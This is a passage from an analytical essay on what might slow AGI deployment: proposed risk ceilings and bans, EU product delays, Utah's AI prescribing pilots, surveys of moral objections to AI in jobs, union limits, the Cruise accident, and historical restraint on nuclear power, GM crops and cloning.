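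A law could instead limit the danger directly. The AI Futures Project suggests capping each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe at 1% per month, as judged by outside assessors. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator could promise both such a ceiling and a delay of no more than a year, so that a foreign rival wouldn't catch up. In the main scenario, without further safety research, the final model's risk would be 57 times what the ceiling allows. Reducing it to the ceiling would take about 17 months even if the developer devoted every chip to safety research.

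Both promises can be kept only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan's central estimate. One plan, which needs slightly higher productivity than that, puts all the chips into safety research first and develops the AI afterwards. Growth in the stock of chips makes up for some of the delay. The stock quadruples in a year, so a developer that starts a year late can keep to the original pace of research with an eighth of its chips instead of half. At the lowest productivity for which this plan works, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

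The plan's success depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured, so a regulator would have to guess. Assessors would also have to agree on what counts as a 1% monthly risk, which makes this ceiling much harder to enforce than a limit on chips. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody has said what "pacing" would mean in practice, and expects policymakers to adopt a flawed version unless someone works out a good one first.

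The most far-reaching proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Because it covers development, it would also apply to systems that firms use only internally. The magazine Reason argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would cover existing systems. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Amodei thinks stopping development entirely is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

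Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Parekh notes that any bill would still need the President's signature. A binding federal limit could therefore take effect in time for the first AGI, but this is far from certain.

### Whether the value of AGI would defeat regulation

Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that regulation would prevent explosive growth. They argue that the gains from full automation would be so large that some country would allow it, and the others would then have to follow or fall behind.

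Europe's experience with earlier AI products supports the first half of this argument:

| Product | What happened | Legal issue | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (2023) | OpenAI blocked it in Italy after an order from the privacy regulator | Privacy | 4 weeks |
| Google's Bard (2023) | Reached the EU after about 180 other countries and territories | Privacy | 9 weeks |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones (2024–25) | Reached the EU after the United States | Competition | 5 months |
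| Meta's AI assistant (2024–25) | Meta paused its European launch, then offered a limited version | Privacy | 9 months |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 vision models (2024) | The licence excluded companies and developers based in the EU | Meta blamed unpredictable regulation | No end date |

Four of the five delays ended within nine months, and none stopped the company from selling or publishing the product elsewhere. Regulation may not explain all of the delay, since a company can blame regulators for a launch its engineers weren't ready for. These were fairly harmless consumer products, and regulators might delay a system longer if they thought it could kill people. Genetically modified crops are a better example of a lasting disagreement. The EU has kept most of them out of its fields since the 1990s, while farmers in the United States, Brazil and Argentina grow them widely.

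The second half of the argument is weaker, because it matters which country allows AGI. Suppose a country with 2% of world output allows it and grows by 18% a year, while everyone else forbids it and grows by 2%. That country would take about 27 years to match the rest of the world's output. It could sell AGI services over the internet much sooner, and other governments would struggle to tell whether a person or a machine had prepared a foreign accountant's report. But it would first need an AGI and the chips to run it. The leading developers are American, and the United States already restricts exports of the best chips.

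China is the realistic alternative to the United States, and its best open models are some months behind. An American ban might therefore delay AGI by those months plus whatever extra time Chinese developers needed without American help. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that the extra time could matter, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. The paper proposes starting with domestic rules and trying to extend them abroad later.

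Erdil and Besiroglu are probably right that regulation in one region wouldn't prevent AGI from being deployed somewhere eventually. But a law in a firm's home country could still block or delay that firm's release, and a delay of several months would be long compared with any that developers chose for themselves in 2026.

### Capture and lost benefits

Critics of strict rules fear *regulatory capture*, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Axios expected Amodei's June proposal to draw accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its own dominance. Frazier (2026) warns in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* that high compliance costs and vague safety standards can favour established companies. To avoid this, SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply their main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but Frazier notes that start-ups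 dispute whether such exemptions spare them the burden.

The objection is not very strong against testing rules with a high threshold, because a company that can afford to train a frontier model can afford to have someone test it. It is stronger against approval rules, because an official could delay one company's model and readily approve another's. Capture can also make rules too weak. Amodei would let government-licensed private organisations do the testing, and if developers could choose their own tester, they would have a reason to pick a lenient one. Officials would need to check the testers' work or assign testers to developers.

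The other main objection is that regulation deprives people of the benefits of AI, and that even the prospect of regulation can discourage invention. Gans cites a study in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after the threat of wider product liability. Delaying AGI could likewise postpone new drugs, and the patients who needed them would probably never know what they had missed.

Amodei proposes regulating AI more strictly while loosening the rules for products developed with it. Drugs typically spend seven or eight years in the American and European approval systems, and he would let regulators accept AI simulations in place of some slow experiments. If that saved a year, patients would get an AGI-designed drug sooner even if regulation delayed the AGI by eleven months. But legislators would have to make both changes, and after a frightening accident they might well restrict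 AI without changing the drug rules.

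## Whether customers, workers and the public would hold AGI back

Few organisations might use an AGI even if every regulator approved its release. Hospitals, banks and law firms would have to change how they operate, their staff might resist, and their customers might refuse to deal with a machine. If adoption were this slow, the developer would lose less by delaying release.

### Why a capable system can sit unused

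Companies often buy AI before they know how to use it. In *AI's anti-change agents*, Peck (2026) reports executives saying that businesses are spending billions of dollars to give staff access to AI but mostly haven't figured out what to do next. In a McKinsey survey of more than 10,000 senior executives in 15 countries, 86% felt their organisations were not well prepared to use AI in daily work. In *The AI revolution will fail unless we redesign how we work*, Zürcher (2026) blames companies for adding AI to ways of working that were already broken.

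*The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026) reports that executives at companies that have adopted AI aggressively keep describing the same pattern, in which a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive within a year. In a company of 1,000, even a tenfold gain in three teams of three would raise total output by about 8%, provided everyone else could use what they produced. Mollick instead describes infighting and confusion about how to coordinate work when three people can do the job of a department. These are anecdotes, and executives may exaggerate their best teams' gains, but they fit the survey.

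Factories had similar trouble with electricity. Many owners first swapped one big steam engine for one big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations, once engineers had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor to suit.

Mistakes are another obstacle, because a buyer needs to know who will pay for them. Suppose an AGI does the $100 accounting job for $35, its developer accepts no responsibility for errors, and an error costs the client $50,000. A human accountant's insurance would cover that loss. The AGI saves the client $65 per job, so it is cheaper overall only if it errs in fewer than 1.3 jobs per 1,000 (65 ÷ 50,000). To be 95% sure of that, the client would have to check about 2,300 jobs and find no errors. A cautious firm might well spend a year on such a trial, even if the system was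 excellent from the start.

Checking also takes up the time that AI was supposed to save, so people skip it. Zürcher describes a partner at a professional services firm who won a contract with an AI-written proposal that neither the partner nor the client had read.

The law also reserves some work for licensed people. About one in five American workers, including doctors, lawyers and electricians, holds a licence. Licensing laws could bar an AGI from prescribing antibiotics even if it knew more medicine than any doctor.

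### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah began to loosen that rule in 2026, one narrow task at a time. State officials can waive state laws for an AI product for one to three years through a "regulatory sandbox". In January they announced that the start-up Doctronic could use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. A human doctor must still issue the first prescription, and the scheme excludes painkillers, injectables and ADHD drugs, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026).

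Doctronic's AI must go through two stages of closer review before doctors check only a sample of its prescription renewals. In the first stage, a doctor must approve every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. After the first 250 patients, the AI issues renewals itself and doctors review the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. IT Brief UK reports that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would make the first stage much longer.

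About seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first stage. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of them approved 97% of the recommended renewals. About two in every 100 requests therefore led to a recommended renewal that no doctor approved. Doctors also thought that 31% of the cases the AI referred to them on clinical grounds hadn't needed referral.

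The doctors worked for Doctronic, so these figures need the independent review that the state has since started. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but the office didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits.

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the state's AI prescription pilot only after it had started. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the board asked the state in April to halt the pilot over safety risks, and the state refused. The two sides have since set up a joint working group. Licensed professionals often have a say in the rules that protect their work, but here another part of the state government could overrule them.

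In October the state went further and let Nolla Health's AI issue first prescriptions, for acne creams and other treatments applied to the skin. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, with 500 patients, the AI prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, a doctor checks a sample every week. The AI can choose only from treatments approved in advance, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The pilot ends in October 2027.

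Small early stages can catch a system that is often wrong, but not one whose errors are rare but serious. If doctors check 100 prescriptions and find no serious errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, and after 250 clean checks it could be as high as 1.2%. That matters little for acne cream, but the state would need far longer stages for a drug that can kill. The time an AGI took to get permission would therefore depend on the danger of each task as well as on the AGI's skill.

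Doctronic has acknowledged that it and its doctors are liable for any problems the AI causes, Drug Topics (2026) reports, and it has bought malpractice insurance that explicitly covers the AI. Even in the later stages, one of its doctors will be listed as the prescriber. A licensing rule can therefore formally remain in force while a machine makes thousands of decisions under one doctor's name, which would protect the profession's status better than its jobs.

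Federal law is less settled. State and federal rules technically bar AI programs from handling prescriptions, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it won't intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's system counts as a medical device that needs federal approval.

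Utah took nine months to move from prescription renewals to a first prescription for acne. That is quick for a medical regulator but slow compared with how often new AI models are released. Utah is only one state, though Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona and notes that Texas and Wyoming have similar programmes.

### Whether organisations set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI will be transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of human and organisational change, including delays like these, will limit the pace of AI's effects on society more than the speed of technical progress will. They still want institutions to reform, for example by finding out whether computer simulations could replace part of a drug trial, and they don't see the slowness as a reason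 to relax or as something to preserve.

One reply is that AGI could spread even if slow organisations don't change, because faster ones can replace them. A bank that takes ten years to reorganise may lose its customers to a rival that takes three, or to a new firm that used AI for everything from the start. Electrification spread partly this way, because building a new factory around small motors was easier than rebuilding an old one. Start-ups also moved first in Utah's experiment with AI physicians. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two established hospital groups, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, later signed on.

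New AI-run firms would also take time to replace existing ones. Suppose they start with 1% of an industry's sales, and the ratio of their sales to everyone else's doubles each year. They would reach half the market in about six and a half years, or a little over three if the ratio doubled every six months. Nobody knows which speed is realistic for firms with hardly any staff, but even at the faster one, replacement would take far longer than a month's delay by a developer.

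Competition also works much better in some industries than in others. A new firm can sell software or advertising copy to anyone in the world within a day, but it needs permission, capital and a reputation to open a hospital, insure a city or audit a public company. Kapoor and colleagues are probably right about heavily regulated industries, where new entrants face the same licensing boards as old firms. Their view is weaker for office work that a customer can buy from someone else.

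Customers may pay a developer long before they benefit from its AI. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year while most executives felt unprepared to use AI. A bank that buys 10,000 accounts without reorganising its work still brings in revenue, though it may stop paying if it sees no results. Slow reorganisation therefore reduces the revenue a developer would lose by withholding an AGI, but by less than the productivity figures alone would suggest. It may also push developers towards selling finished work, such as completed audits, which customers can use without reorganising.

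Little of this applies when a developer uses an AGI for its own AI research, because its staff know the system better than anyone else and a rejected experiment doesn't harm a client.

### Jobs that people would keep for people

Some people object to AI in a job however well it performs. In *Performance or Principle*, an October 2025 working paper, Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School measured how common this objection is. They surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations, including cashiers and clergy. Each adult rated ten chosen at random, which gave about 25 ratings per occupation.

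*Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026) reports a study in which people said whether AI, with its current abilities, should help workers in a given job or take over its core tasks. They then answered again, imagining an AI that outperformed humans at those tasks and cost much less. Seven further statements measured whether they thought using AI in the job was wrong in itself. According to the seminar slides, one read, "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines."

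The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* reports that a majority of respondents supported automating 30% of occupations with the AI of 2025, and 58% if the AI were better and cheaper. About 12% of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, stayed off-limits however good or cheap the AI was. In most of the remaining 30% or so, people were still reluctant, but their moral objections were weaker or more mixed.

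The second question comes close to describing an AGI, so the jump from 30% to 58% suggests that much of today's resistance would fade if one appeared. But the percentages count occupations rather than workers, so a rare job counts as much as a common one. With only about 25 ratings each, many occupations could also have been wrongly counted as having or lacking a majority by chance. Friis and Riley called an occupation repugnant only if its score was clearly above the midpoint of the scale, so a larger survey might well classify more than 12% as repugnant.

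Other research has found that people who object to uses of AI seldom do so on practical grounds. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, found that most participants didn't oppose the uses of AI they were asked about, but that most of those who did would keep their view even if AI proved beneficial. *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, a 2025 study by Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, covered 100 uses of AI and found that reduced accountability was one of five perceived qualities that largely predicted how acceptable Americans found each use. This finding is more useful to a developer because a firm can do something about accountability, as Doctronic did by accepting liability.

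Survey answers may still be a poor guide to what people buy. Objecting to AI in a survey costs nothing, whereas a parent who refuses an AI tutor may have to pay $60 an hour for a human one. Therapy is among the jobs that respondents said AI should not do, yet many people already tell chatbots their troubles, perhaps because chatbots are free and available at any hour. The buyer is also often a company, whose customers may never learn that a machine did the work.

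Attitudes seem to affect behaviour somewhat. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a later result from de Mello's group, in which people one standard deviation higher on a scale of moral objection used AI 42% less. The objection was measured up to 573 days before the behaviour, so it wasn't just an excuse people invented afterwards. But a third factor, such as a job in the arts, could have caused both.

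People also accept AI for some tasks within a job and reject it for others, which a question about whole occupations can't capture. Downes and colleagues interviewed an academic who would let AI pick out the key points for a lecture but not write the lecture. If customers think this way, an AGI could do most of a therapist's or a priest's paperwork without their objecting. Moral objections would then prevent automation only of the work customers see, which may be a small part of the job's cost.

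### Writers, dockworkers and driverless cars

Organised workers have won written limits on automation, even where the public had no strong view. Hollywood's film and television writers struck for 148 days in 2023. Under the three-year contract that followed, studios couldn't treat AI-generated text as a writer's work or use it to reduce a writer's credit and pay. Studios also couldn't require writers to use AI, and had to tell writers if any material they were given was AI-generated. Studios could still use AI in other ways, and the two sides left open whether studios could train AI on old scripts.

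About 45,000 American dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024, and their contract, which runs until 2030, bans fully automated equipment. Ports can bring in partly automated cranes only if they guarantee jobs for union members.

Dockworkers and screenwriters both had bargaining power because their employers couldn't quickly replace their work. A ship full of bananas has to unload at a port, and no AI in 2023 could write scripts well enough for a studio. An AGI would weaken this power in office work, because an employer could give the strikers' tasks to the AGI. Dockworkers would keep their bargaining power for longer, since an AGI as defined here does only cognitive work. Union limits on AI also cover only the employers who sign them, so a new film company with no union contract could use as much AI as it liked.

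Resistance to driverless cars was more scattered, coming from taxi drivers, city officials and residents, some of whom disabled cars in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on the bonnets. An accident there in October 2023 did far more to hold the cars back. A human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's permits, saying the company had withheld video of the dragging. Cruise then took all its driverless cars off American roads, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

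The accident ended Cruise's service and left the market to its main rival, Waymo, which had a better record. Waymo's paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 250,000 a week in April 2025. The public thus punished a careless firm without stopping the technology. Cruise's example gives an AGI developer reason to worry about losing everything after an accident, but its rivals might conclude that they would benefit.

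Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to driverless cars, even though they are safer than human drivers, as a case where protecting the status quo hinders progress. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If replacing all human drivers with driverless cars would halve that number, each month of delay means nearly 1,700 avoidable deaths. Taxi drivers know what they stand to lose and can organise to resist the change, but the people it would save can't organise because nobody knows who they are.

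### Technologies that societies held back

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues against the common assumption that a sufficiently profitable technology is unstoppable. She lists valuable technologies that she thinks the world has pursued far more slowly than it could have because of concerns about safety or ethics, including nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) food and human cloning. Her colleagues collect such cases in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for actors who gave up substantial value because of harm to others. That is close to restraint as defined here. Because the collection contains only successes, it can show what they had in common but not how often restraint fails.

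Of the three, nuclear power involves the most money. If reactors supplied a further 30% of the world's electricity and saved $20 per megawatt-hour, the gain would be nearly $190 billion a year, but recent Western reactors have cost so much that there might be no saving at all. Protesters, courts and regulators slowed construction, especially after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. American utilities were already cancelling orders before either accident because of rising costs, which were partly due to regulation. Restraint spread to much of the West, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. But France still gets most of its electricity from nuclear power, and China is building more reactors than any other country.

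GM crops raised farmers' incomes by about $19 billion in 2020, according to the economist Graham Brookes, whose research has received industry funding. European shoppers and supermarkets turned against GM crops in the late 1990s, and governments followed. Zambia refused GM maize as food aid during a hunger crisis in 2002, partly because it feared losing exports to Europe. But the EU still imports millions of tonnes of GM soya to feed its animals, and Europeans have kept eating the meat, which carries no GM label, largely without noticing.

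Restraint has held best with human reproductive cloning. Dozens of countries banned it in the years after scientists announced the cloned sheep Dolly in 1997. Nobody has produced a verified human clone, even in places with no ban. The commercial loss is small. If 10,000 couples a year would pay $200,000 each, the market would be worth $2 billion a year. Grace thinks that altering human reproduction could make a country more competitive, yet countries have held back without a binding treaty. China imprisoned one of its scientists for editing the genes of embryos that became babies.

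A fourth case, geoengineering, is closer to AGI in scale. It means deliberately cooling the planet, for example by spraying reflective particles high in the atmosphere. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts its value at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century, but no country has deployed it.

| Technology | Rough value of wider use, per year | Who held it back | How far restraint spread |
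|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Up to about $190 billion | Protesters, regulators, utilities facing high costs | Much of the West, but not France or China |
| GM crops | Tens of billions of dollars | Shoppers, supermarkets and governments in Europe | Europe and some trading partners |
| Human reproductive cloning | About $2 billion | Scientists and legislators | Almost everywhere |
| Geoengineering | $1 trillion to $10 trillion by mid-century | Scientists, among others | Almost everywhere |

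The nuclear and cloning figures are only illustrations, but the order of the rows suggests that restraint depends less on a technology's value to the world than on how much the people deciding about it can earn. Restraint was most widespread for cloning, which few people wanted to buy, and for geoengineering, which nobody can sell because a cooler climate benefits people whether they pay or not. It was patchier where farmers or power companies could make money.

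Restraint harmed people in some of these cases. Scientists announced golden rice, a GM crop meant to prevent blindness and death from vitamin A deficiency, in 2000. The Philippines approved it for farmers in 2021, but a court there revoked the approval in 2024. Grace also mentions the American ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s. The infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide during that time. The ban wasn't responsible for all those deaths, since other countries could have run trials and a vaccine might not have worked, but thirty years is a long time to keep a precaution without finding out how much harm it does.

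### How well the comparison fits AGI

An AGI would be worth far more to its customers than any technology in the table that a firm can sell. By the earlier estimates, its developers might keep only a few hundred billion dollars a year, similar to the illustrative gain from nuclear power, and customers would keep most of the other $12 trillion or so. Unlike geoengineering, which has no customers to lobby for it, an AGI would have customers in almost every industry, and they would lobby a government that blocked it.

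AGI would also be easier to copy than GM seed, which has to be carried across a border and grown. Even so, farmers in southern Brazil planted GM soya smuggled from Argentina for years while it was illegal, and in 2003 the government gave in and let them sell the harvest. If a developer published an AGI's files or a thief stole them, anyone with a fast connection could copy them in hours. The copy would still need a lot of expensive chips to do much work, and in that way AGI is a little like a reactor.

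The third difference is that people could use an AGI without anyone noticing. Inspectors can see a reactor from the air and test a field of maize, but they can't tell from a finished contract whether an AGI drafted it. Shoppers could miss an AGI's role in a product just as Europeans can buy meat without a label saying that the animal ate genetically modified feed. People who refuse to talk to an AI doctor may happily take a drug that an AGI designed, and they would struggle to avoid every company that used one for its accounts. Large data centres are easy to spot, so a government could limit where an AGI runs much more easily than what people do with it.

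Timing also matters. Legislators banned human cloning before it had any customers, and European shoppers could reject GM food because conventional food cost about the same. Office workers in 2026 already use AI every day. If AGI reaches them as the next version of a tool they rely on, they may have no obvious moment to refuse it.
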